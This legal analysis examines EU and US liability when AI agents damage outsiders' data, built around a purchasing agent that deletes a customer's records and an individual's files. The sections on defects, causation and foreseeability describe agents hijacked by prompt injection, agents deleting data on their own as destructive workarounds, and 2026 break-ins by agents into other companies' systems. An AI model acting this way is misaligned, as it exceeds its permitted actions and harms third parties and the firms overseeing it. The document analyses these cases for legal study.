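*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which left products released on that day outside both directives, because the old one continues to apply only to products released earlier. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

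Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Sweden's bill would take effect only on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

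Late transposition matters because nobody can enforce an untransposed directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe damages for the delay, but suing a government is impractical for a loss of €1,500.

If the purchasing agent was on sale before 9 December, the old rules apply, which do not clearly cover software and do not mention data. A substantial modification can bring an older agent under the new rules. According to the directive's recitals, a software update or an AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification.

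### Who may sue, and for what?

Article 4 of the directive expressly includes software in the definition of a product, however the company supplies it. An agent that people use only in a browser therefore counts, although the Cyber Resilience Act usually excludes such agents. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product may claim compensation, even if they did not buy or use it. An insurer that has paid the victim can take over the claim.

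The directive compensates only these kinds of damage, together with the material losses that result from them:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data "not used for professional purposes".

The €1,500 that the individual spent on recovering files fits the last category. The old €500 threshold for property damage is gone, as Januschewsky notes, so small claims are possible. Other financial loss remains outside the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that companies selling agents under their own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. If the agent had tricked the individual into paying a €1,500 invoice, the directive would not cover the loss.

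The Swedish parliament's committee describes the new compensation for lost data as covering pure economic loss, which is usually excluded.

The individual still faces a problem with the wording on data. Property is covered if its owner uses it even partly for private purposes, but a recital excludes data with any professional use. The personal files were on a business portal, and the customer may have been using them for its business. Article 6 does not specify whose use matters. It would make little sense for a person's private files to lose protection because a company stored them, but a defendant has good reason to argue that they do.

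The customer's position is clearer. It is not a natural person, and its forecasts are professional data.

### What makes an agent defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. The public's expectations count, not the buyer's, so the test protects strangers' files as well as the logistics firm's. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning, the effect of other products used with it, and safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements.

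This test suits an *agent acting on its own* much better than Article 15 of the AI Act does, because only the product's lack of safety matters. According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. The provider could blame the employee's vague instruction, but clearing mismatches is an ordinary use of a purchasing agent, and the public can reasonably expect such software not to erase other people's files while doing so.

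In the *hijacked agent* case, a successful prompt injection does not prove that the agent was defective, because no developer can yet prevent them all. The claimant's better argument is that the agent came with permission to delete records on other companies' systems, which it didn't need, and that the provider could easily have made it safer by leaving that permission out. This argument is weaker if the provider shipped the agent with read-only access and the logistics firm changed the setting against the provider's advice.

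The *manager's order* is the hardest case to bring within Article 7. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, but the recitals mention inattentive machine operators and children, whose misuse is very different from a manager destroying evidence. An agent is arguably not defective just because it obeys an authorised user. The claim would be stronger if the provider had advertised that its agent refuses such instructions.

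A better product does not by itself make an older one defective, so the fact that Anthropic's newer models did better in its simulation would not settle a claim about an older model. A claimant could still use those results as evidence of what was technically possible, if the improvement was available while the provider still controlled the older model.

### Which companies are liable?

| Company | When it is liable | How it might avoid liability |
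|---|---|---|
| Provider | It made the agent or sells it under its own name | By showing that the agent was not defective |
| Model developer | Its model was a defective component that made the agent defective | By proving that the provider's design or instructions caused the defect |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | Software sold online may have neither |
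| Distributor | It cannot name a liable company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request | By naming one in time |
| Deployer | It built the agent for its own use or, in some cases, substantially modified it | By showing that it only used the agent |

If several companies are liable, the individual can collect the full €1,500 from any of them. No contract, including the provider's terms of service, can exclude or limit that liability to the individual.

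The logistics firm chose the agent's task, accounts and permissions, but it normally owes nothing under the directive because a deployer is not a manufacturer. The result would be different if the firm's own engineers had built the agent, because Article 4 treats someone who develops a product for their own use as its manufacturer.

An AI company that tests agents on its own premises may escape that rule, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. "Putting into service" means first use *in the Union* in the course of a commercial activity. A laboratory running an unreleased model on American servers therefore has a strong defence, even if the agent deletes files in Europe. The victim would have to argue that an agent is in use wherever it acts.

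A deployer may also become liable if it substantially modifies an agent outside the manufacturer's control. Where product safety rules set no threshold for substantial modification, a change qualifies only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or raises the risk. Giving a read-only agent the power to delete might qualify. If the provider offered deletion as an ordinary setting, it presumably foresaw the change, which would then not qualify.

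A company that modifies a product becomes liable only if it then markets the product or puts it into service, but the definition of "putting into service" excludes products already on the market. On a literal reading, a firm that buys an agent and modifies it only for its own use may never become liable. A court could avoid this result by treating the modified agent as a new product.

### Does a hijacker's act reduce the provider's liability?

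Under Article 13(1), a company remains fully liable when a defect and "an act or omission of a third party" together cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, which fits the hijacked purchasing agent well. The provider cannot reduce the compensation by the attacker's share of the blame or tell the individual to pursue the attacker instead. The provider may try to recover the money from the attacker, so it bears the risk that nobody finds the attacker, rather than the individual.

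Article 13 does not create liability without a defect. The individual must still show that the agent was less safe than the public could expect and that this helped cause the loss. If the provider had confined the agent sensibly and an exceptionally skilled attacker still got through, there may be no liability for Article 13 to preserve.

The rule also applies to third parties who are not attackers. The manager and the customer are both third parties in relation to the provider, so neither's conduct reduces the individual's claim, even though the customer's portal gave the firm's staff deletion rights they did not need. By contrast, the AI Act's cybersecurity rule probably does not cover the manager.

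A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was also at fault. A provider might argue that the injured person should have kept a backup.

### Proving the claim

The individual must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is in another company's logs. Once the claim is plausible, Article 9 requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. Test results and reports of earlier incidents would be obvious requests.

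However, Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The logistics firm holds many of the most useful logs and will usually not be a defendant, so the individual may have to rely on national procedure to get them. National rules also differ on the form of disclosure. According to Covington (2025, updated August 2026), Denmark's draft law lets courts order defendants to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's approach does not. The Danish version would greatly help a private claimant facing months of raw agent logs.

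The court presumes that the agent was defective if the provider fails to disclose what it must, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. Files disappearing overnight may look like an obvious malfunction, but the provider will answer that the agent completed its task. If the product is shown to be defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

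Article 10(4) may be more useful in cases involving agents. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely for the court to presume it. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". That may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids states from going further than its rules. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

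Few of the defences help the provider of an agent. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release, but not if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Recital 31 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act confirms that a lack of security updates could make a manufacturer liable.

The directive also excuses defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Prompt injection was publicly known well before December 2026, and destructive workarounds became publicly known during that year. The defence depends on whether a defect was discoverable, not whether anyone knew how to fix it, so a provider cannot establish it by showing that prompt injection has no complete fix. Finland does not allow this defence at all, according to Covington.

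The individual has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. This helps outsiders who do not learn for months whose agent was responsible. In cases like this one, the right to compensation still ends ten years after the product's release, unless the individual has sued by then.

### What can the customer claim in Germany?

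The directive does not affect national claims on other grounds, so the customer can still sue for carelessness. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, the law of the country where the damage occurs normally governs such a claim, and the outcome can differ sharply even between neighbouring countries.

Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code covers intentional or negligent injury to life, body, health, freedom, property or a comparable right. It does not cover pure economic loss, so the customer must show that the deletion damaged something it owned.

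A Karlsruhe appeal court held in 1995 that destroying data on a hard disk injures the disk owner's property, because it changes the physical storage medium. If the customer runs the portal on its own server, much of the €300,000 would be recoverable because it follows from damage to property. If the customer rents space from a cloud company, it does not own the disk, and its claim is much weaker even if the conduct was just as bad. For this reason, some German scholars argue for a separate right in one's own data.

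The customer must also prove fault. German courts expect anyone who creates a source of danger to take reasonable precautions to protect others. In the variants where the agent is hijacked or acts on its own, the logistics firm's most obvious failure is giving the agent deletion rights it never needed.

The manager's order is easier to litigate. Section 826 covers intentional harm that offends good morals, including pure economic loss. The firm is automatically liable for the acts of its senior representatives, but it can avoid liability for the acts of ordinary employees by proving that it selected and supervised them carefully. An AI agent is not a person, so the rule on employees doesn't apply to it directly, although some scholars would extend it by analogy.

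Suing under the freight contract may be the customer's best option. German contract law protects purely financial interests and requires each party to respect the other's property and interests. That duty plausibly covers how the firm's software behaves in a portal that the firm may enter only to read forecasts. Once the customer proves a breach, the firm has to prove that it was not at fault. However, the contract may limit how much the customer can recover, and the individual has no contract to rely on.

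### What can the customer claim in France?

French law has a broader rule. Articles 1240 and 1241 of the Civil Code make people liable for damage they cause through fault, including negligence, and do not limit liability to a list of protected interests. A claim therefore does not depend on who owns the disk or whether data counts as property. The loss must be certain and result directly from the fault, so the customer would still have to document the business it lost.

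If the deletion breached the freight contract, the customer must normally sue the firm under that contract rather than in tort. It can recover only losses that were foreseeable when the parties signed, unless the breach was intentional or grossly careless. The customer can sue the provider in tort because they have no contract with each other. The individual can sue both the firm and the provider in tort, and French courts let people outside a contract rely on its breach as the fault that harmed them.

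France also holds people strictly liable for damage done by things in their custody, meaning things they have the power to use, direct and control. In *Franck* (1941), a case about a stolen car, the Court of Cassation held that the owner had lost custody to the thief. A logistics firm whose agent was hijacked would argue that it had likewise lost custody to the hijacker, but this argument would not help if the agent acted on its own. The customer's contract may again prevent a claim under this rule, and it is uncertain whether software counts as a "thing".

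A strict liability claim against the provider is also possible. In *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that the 1985 directive did not stop member states from extending strict product liability to professional property. France's existing rules make no exception for such property. The new directive harmonises protection only for natural persons, so France can probably keep this extension. But the existing French rules do not clearly cover deleted data, and France had published no draft of its new law when Reed Smith surveyed the member states.

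### How a regulatory breach helps a claimant

A breach of the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act can spare a claimant from having to prove that a product was defective, though it does not automatically entitle anyone to compensation. Under Article 10(2)(b) of the Product Liability Directive, the court presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered". An individual whose personal files were destroyed by an agent could argue that the AI Act's robustness duty has this aim, because the Act protects fundamental rights, including data protection. The presumption will help little at first, since neither the robustness duty nor the main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act apply yet.

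German law gives businesses a similar claim under section 823(2) of the Civil Code, for breach of a *protective statute*. This is a rule meant at least partly to protect particular people against the kind of harm that occurred. The claim can cover pure economic loss if the statute protects against it. In the misuse variant, the criminal offence of unlawfully deleting data may well qualify as a protective statute, but it requires intent, so the customer could not use it against a firm that was only careless.

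Whether EU safety rules are protective statutes depends on their purpose, and German courts have had to change their position before. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice held that EU vehicle approval rules did not protect car buyers' financial interests. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), a case about diesel emissions. The German court then allowed buyers to claim 5% to 15% of the purchase price, even if the manufacturer was only negligent.

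On this reasoning, the customer's strongest future argument against the provider would rest on the outward-facing requirement in the Cyber Resilience Act. A claim under the AI Act would be harder, because lost business may fall outside the interests it protects. If NIS2 covers the logistics firm, the customer could cite the firm's duty to limit the impact of incidents on other services. A court might reply that NIS2 protects the public's supply of important services, not one business's income.

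French courts generally treat the breach of a legal duty as a fault in itself. The customer would need to argue less about the rule's purpose, but would still have to show that the breach caused its loss.

### Suing the deployer under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for damage caused by an infringement of the regulation, including distress as well as financial loss. Its main advantage over the Product Liability Directive is that people can claim against the deployer, here the logistics firm, if it was a controller or processor of the individual's files.

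The EU's Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that an infringement alone does not entitle a person to compensation, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The claimant must prove the infringement and the resulting damage. The controller then avoids liability only by proving that it was "not in any way responsible".

This is difficult to prove when the controller's own staff caused the damage. In *juris* (2024), the Court held that a controller cannot avoid liability merely by showing that someone acting under its authority ignored its instructions. The firm therefore could not escape liability for the manager's order just by showing that its policy prohibited deleting evidence. In the hijacking variant, unnecessary deletion rights would make it harder for the firm to prove that its security was appropriate.

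The individual could also sue the customer for leaving the files poorly protected. The customer, itself a victim, might then have to pay the €1,500 and try to recover it from the firm.

### Would the withdrawn AI Liability Directive have helped?

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 for businesses and individuals who must prove fault under national law to claim compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume a breach of the duty of care if a company refused. Courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's harmful output, or its failure to produce an output, if the claimant showed that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage and the causal link was reasonably likely. For providers of high-risk systems, the breaches listed in the proposal included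 failing to meet the AI Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements.

This would have let outsiders rely on the robustness duty when claiming compensation. If an agent that screens job applicants had been hijacked and had damaged another company's data, that company could have used the provider's breach of the duty to establish fault and then relied on the presumption of causation.

The proposal would have done much less in the worked example. The purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. The presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove, which is unlikely because the logs would probably show that the agent deleted the records. The customer's harder problems are proving carelessness and, in Germany, showing that deleted data counts as property, which the proposal left to national law.

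The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying that no agreement on it was foreseeable. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The break-ins of 2026 revived the debate over the withdrawal. In the European Parliament in October, Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wants a liability act that goes further than the old proposal by also covering testing and development. This would address a gap, because the Product Liability Directive may not apply at all to a laboratory that runs an unreleased agent outside the EU. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

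Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that parts of it are not yet in force. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen has also said the Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). A guest on that programme names Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the law, so the division is not purely between left and right.

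The new product liability rules have not yet been tested in court, so opponents of further rules have a reasonable point about timing. But the AI Act gives victims no compensation, so it cannot replace a liability law however well regulators enforce it. A stronger argument against reviving the old text is that doing so would add more procedure and leave the largest national differences in place. A new proposal would help the customer more if it settled when a business can recover the cost of deleted data.

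Member states can create liability without waiting for an EU rule. The EU has also dropped a rule that would have required states to make companies liable for breaching their human rights duties in supply chains. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, argues that states should provide for such liability anyway, so that victims can enforce the duties themselves. A national parliament could similarly make a company liable when its AI agent harms another business. The Product Liability Directive does not prevent this, because it limits only how far states may change the protection of natural persons against defective products.

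## When would US courts hold a company liable?

The United States has no general law that requires AI systems to be robust. State courts impose much of the same requirement through tort law, by asking whether a company took reasonable care and whether its product had a defective design. If the events in the worked example happened in the US, the customer and the individual would usually have to prove that someone was careless. Both would also struggle to show that deleted data is a loss that negligence law covers. They would have an easier case after the manager's order, because broader rules apply to intentional wrongs.

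Tort law differs between states, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out. Lawyers therefore often start from the Restatements, which are summaries of US law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and lawyers. Restatements bind only the courts that have adopted them, but many courts follow them.

Courts have had few chances to apply these rules to agents. Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue over the July break-in, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. A non-profit organisation has sued OpenAI, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", a claim that OpenAI calls meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California also sued OpenAI in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging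 Face attack by its AI agents*).

### Does a company owe strangers a duty of care?

Under the Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care, even to people with whom they have no contract. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Ramakrishnan also stresses that negligence law protects everyone a risky activity might foreseeably injure, whether or not they are customers.

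However, physical harm means injury to a person or damage to land or tangible property, and an agent that deletes records may cause neither. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that without physical harm, a deployer's duty depends on its relationship with the victim. The logistics firm has a relationship with its customer through the freight contract, but the provider and the model developer do not. Nobody in the example has a relationship with the individual.

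States also disagree about who decides whether harm was foreseeable. In some, a judge considers foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists and can dismiss the claim before a jury hears it. The Restatement leaves the question mainly to the jury, at a later stage. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that duty is the stage that most needs reform and proposes clear categories that favour claimants. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help either outsider here.

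### What counts as carelessness?

A well-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose the purchasing agent has a 1% chance each year of deleting the customer's records and the individual's files. The expected loss is 0.01 × €301,500, or €3,015 a year. If the firm could have made the agent's access read-only for €200, it was careless not to do so. On the same figures, it would not have to pay someone €40,000 a year to approve every action. Courts rarely have such precise numbers, but the formula shows how they weigh the cost of a precaution against the loss it would prevent.

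Herbosch uses this kind of reasoning to argue that existing negligence law is adequate for agents. He asks whether the deployer chose a suitable agent and supervised it diligently. He thinks developers should build reliable software and give adequate instructions, including a warning that the agent can make mistakes, but need not keep testing once the cost of more testing outweighs the benefit. He cites Article 15 of the EU AI Act as a statutory version of the standard for developers. In the US, a jury would apply that standard after the harm, without a list of high-risk uses.

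Following common practice does not guarantee a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners responsible for failing to carry working radios, although most of the industry did not carry them. A court could likewise find a logistics firm negligent even if all its competitors give their AI agents the same broad permissions.

Carelessness is easier to prove in the US than in much of Europe because, before trial, claimants can demand documents and testimony from the defendant and subpoena other companies. Someone who sues only the provider can therefore still seek the logistics firm's logs.

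Courts can also infer carelessness from the event itself. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, gives the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light. The inference is weaker after a successful prompt injection, because reasonable care cannot always prevent one.

The customer's own conduct also matters, because the customer gave the firm's staff deletion rights they did not need. Most states would reduce the customer's compensation by its share of the fault. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, a claimant whose own carelessness contributed to the harm can lose a negligence claim completely.

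### Does the hijacker break the chain of causation?

The claimant must show that the carelessness caused the harm, and that the connection is close enough for liability. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that agents create long, branching and partly opaque causal chains that will be hard to analyse under tort law. The chain in the worked example is shorter, but tracing it depends on someone having kept the logs.

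An attacker's crime generally does not relieve a defendant of responsibility if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), a school left chemicals unsecured, two teenagers stole some, and a younger child found them and suffered burns. New York's highest court held the school authorities liable because theft was the danger they should have guarded against.

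This reasoning applies well to prompt injection. Limited permissions and input filters exist partly to contain such attacks, so a provider or deployer that omits them cannot easily argue that the attack was unforeseeable. An extraordinary attack might still break the chain of causation. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected claims against fertiliser makers over the Oklahoma City bombing, partly because it considered the bombers' conduct unforeseeable.

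OpenAI similarly argues in lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A provider whose agent deletes records is in a weaker position, because its own product carries out the harmful act.

The manager's order makes causation an issue only for the provider and the model developer, who would argue that a person deliberately misused a working product. Courts differ on how far companies must guard against other people's crimes. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed shooting victims no duty to market their guns more carefully.

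### What did the 2026 incidents make foreseeable?

Herbosch explains that negligence law requires only the general type of harm to be foreseeable, not the particular sequence of actions that led to it. He is confident partly because he thinks current AI systems perform limited tasks with easily identified dangers, and he accepts that greater autonomy could change this.

Agents have become more autonomous since he wrote, but the break-ins of 2026 have made intrusion into other companies' systems a recognised danger. Independent Tribune reports that more frequent incidents could make it easier to call such harm foreseeable.

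Courts judge conduct by what the defendant knew, or should have known, when it acted, so a provider that released an agent in early 2026 has a better defence than one that released the same agent in November. Whether the provider knew of specific warnings can matter even more than the release date. The non-profit's complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before they reached Hugging Face (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

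A jury would not expect a logistics firm to read every safety assessment that AI companies publish, but it would expect more of the provider, which chose the model and sells the agent as fit for business use. Herbosch argues that deployers should bear more responsibility as they learn more about the agent. If the provider clearly warned the firm about destructive workarounds, the firm would therefore find it much harder to excuse continuing to give the agent broad permissions.

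### Can the business recover its €300,000?

The main obstacle is the economic loss rule, under which negligence law imposes no general duty to avoid causing pure economic loss. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged the propeller of a chartered ship, and the charterer lost the use of the ship. The Supreme Court denied the charterer compensation because the damaged property belonged to someone else.

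As in Germany, the customer's claim therefore depends largely on whether deleting the records damaged its property.

US courts have disagreed, often in insurance disputes, about whether losing data counts as property damage. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of computer programming and functionality after a power cut as physical damage. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision settles what a negligence claimant can recover. The customer would have a better argument if it owned the server and the deletion stopped the server from working properly.

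Some states make exceptions when the defendant has a special relationship with the claimant. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), California's Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a contractor whose delays had disrupted its business, partly because the work was meant to affect that restaurant. But in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court rejected claims by local businesses that lost customers because of a gas leak. The logistics firm's customer is more like the restaurant if it sues the firm, which connected its agent to the customer's portal, and more like one of the many businesses near the leak if it sues the provider.

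New Jersey law allows recovery more readily. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), the state's Supreme Court let an identifiable group recover economic losses if the defendant should have known that the group was at particular risk. The business customers whose portals an agent uses could be such a group.

The customer may again do better suing the firm under the freight contract, because US contract law generally does not require proof of fault. The individual lacks that option and faces the same uncertainty about whether deleted files are property. Unlike the EU's new Product Liability Directive, US tort law has no general rule compensating people for destroyed personal data.

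Ramakrishnan calls gaps like these "remedial black holes". In one of his examples, a model repeatedly enters someone's online database without deleting anything, and the owner has to spend heavily on investigation and protection. He argues that existing tort law offers no remedy for that expense. The customer would be in much the same position if the purchasing agent had only copied its forecasts.

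The manager's order avoids much of this difficulty. A user who directs an AI system to cause harm commits an intentional tort, according to Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*. One possible claim is conversion, which covers serious interference with another person's property. New York's highest court held in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007) that conversion can apply to electronic records.

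### Is an agent a product or a service?

Product liability lets a claimant sue a commercial seller over a defective product without always having to prove carelessness. Bystanders can claim too, as California's Supreme Court confirmed in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). But product liability traditionally applies to tangible goods, and courts have sometimes treated software as a service.

In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued after her teenage son's suicide. The court treated the app as a product where her claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas and expressions in its conversations. It also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The model developer in the worked example could be liable on the same theory.

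The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI still denies that ChatGPT is a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Lawyers McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) write in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that some jurisdictions are beginning to treat AI platforms as products. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would settle the question for the most advanced AI models.

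Herbosch expects courts to classify agents as products, but thinks the argument for classifying them as services is stronger when the manufacturer runs the system and charges for its output. Many business agents work that way. The purchasing agent's legal status might therefore depend on whether it runs on the firm's computers or the provider's, even though a customer whose records it deletes suffers the same harm either way.

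Product liability would not cover every agent even if courts accepted this classification. A model that a laboratory tests or uses internally has not gone on sale, so most of the 2026 break-ins would fall under negligence law. Product liability also excludes pure economic loss, so the customer whose data was deleted would face the same problem.

### What would a safer design look like?

US law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. The purchasing agent's main weakness is its design. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe.

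Giving the agent read-only access to other companies' systems is the obvious alternative design, both when the agent is hijacked and when it acts on its own. A claim based on a better-trained model would be harder to prove, because the claimant would have to show that the improvement was feasible when the provider sold the agent.

A locked read-only setting would also have stopped the manager. The provider could reply that customers legitimately need to change permissions, and that no design can anticipate every dishonest user. It might be fairer to ask whether a reasonable design would have included an approval step that alerts someone outside the manager's department.

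Some states also ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect. This test works poorly for outsiders because they are not the consumers. In *Gaines-Tabb*, the court rejected the design claim partly because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. By that reasoning, an agent that deletes evidence on the manager's order is working as its user expected.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, defends the test by arguing that well-warned consumers do not expect AI to be risk-free, so harm alone does not prove a malfunction. His view may have extra influence because he leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. His argument is weaker when applied to the customer, since any warning went to the logistics firm.

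### Can an employer's liability extend to software?

Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for torts that its employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was careful. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, the customer would not have to prove that anyone at the firm was negligent.

The Restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, because only a person can be a legal agent. Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend agency doctrine to AI agents, which existing law does not do.

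Such an extension would work best for an agent acting on its own. An employee is outside the scope of employment when following an independent course of conduct not meant to serve the employer at all. The purchasing agent deleted the forecasts to finish the firm's task, so its conduct would probably be within the scope. A hijacked agent serves the attacker, and the firm could compare it to an employee bribed to work for someone else.

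The firm can already be liable for the manager's conduct under the ordinary rule, even if courts don't extend that rule to software. The deletion probably falls within the scope of employment if the manager meant it to help the firm in its dispute, but it might not if the manager acted purely out of a personal grudge.

Ramakrishnan identifies further problems with treating models as employees. A developer that has released a model to others is no longer its employer in any ordinary sense. Courts would also have to decide when a model is "negligent", and there may be no sensible group of people or systems to compare it with. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether the company acted reasonably in releasing a model that might do harm.

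In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's screening software had unlawfully rejected him for more than 100 jobs. On 12 July 2024, a federal court in California allowed some of his claims to proceed, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains. The ruling did not decide whether companies are liable for the actions of software agents.

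The court held that a third party can be liable as an employer's agent when the employer has delegated traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. In a passage quoted by the law firm Seyfarth, the court relied on the allegation that Workday's software was "participating in the decision-making process" instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria. But it rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

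The "agent" in this ruling was Workday, a company, and the court was interpreting anti-discrimination statutes. It did not hold that software can be an employee or that employers are automatically liable for what software does. The court also ruled at an early stage, when it had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. Its reasoning could still help outsiders argue that a provider cannot call its product a passive tool when that product makes the customer's decisions.

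### Is running an agent abnormally dangerous?

Courts impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the Restatement, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

A purchasing agent meets neither part of this test. Businesses commonly use such software. Some risk of prompt injection remains despite reasonable care, but the test requires a risk of serious physical harm, and a purchasing agent mainly endangers data and money.

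The argument for strict liability is stronger against a laboratory that tests hacking agents with their safeguards removed, because few companies do this and an escaped agent might reach a hospital or a power network. But the laboratory can greatly reduce the danger by disconnecting the test from the internet. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a chemical shipment because careful handling could have prevented the leak. A court could apply negligence law to AI tests for the same reason.

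Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that the maker's testing, release decisions, monitoring or safeguards were poor. His prediction fits the existing rules, and it matters most when reasonable precautions could not have stopped a hijacking.

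### Which scholarly approach would help outsiders?

Scholars disagree about how much the law needs to change. Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that companies should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with an AI agent. They say AI programs lack human intentions, so courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and should hold the people and companies behind it to objective standards. Ramakrishnan, by contrast, thinks an agent that pursues goals can have intentions in the relevant legal sense, whether or not it is conscious.

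In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue that courts and legislators should use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the setting, rather than a single rule for all AI. They also argue that AI is not too opaque for tort law, because a court can judge a company's conduct or a product's design without knowing how the system reached its decision. Sharkey had earlier presented product liability as one of the most promising approaches, in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

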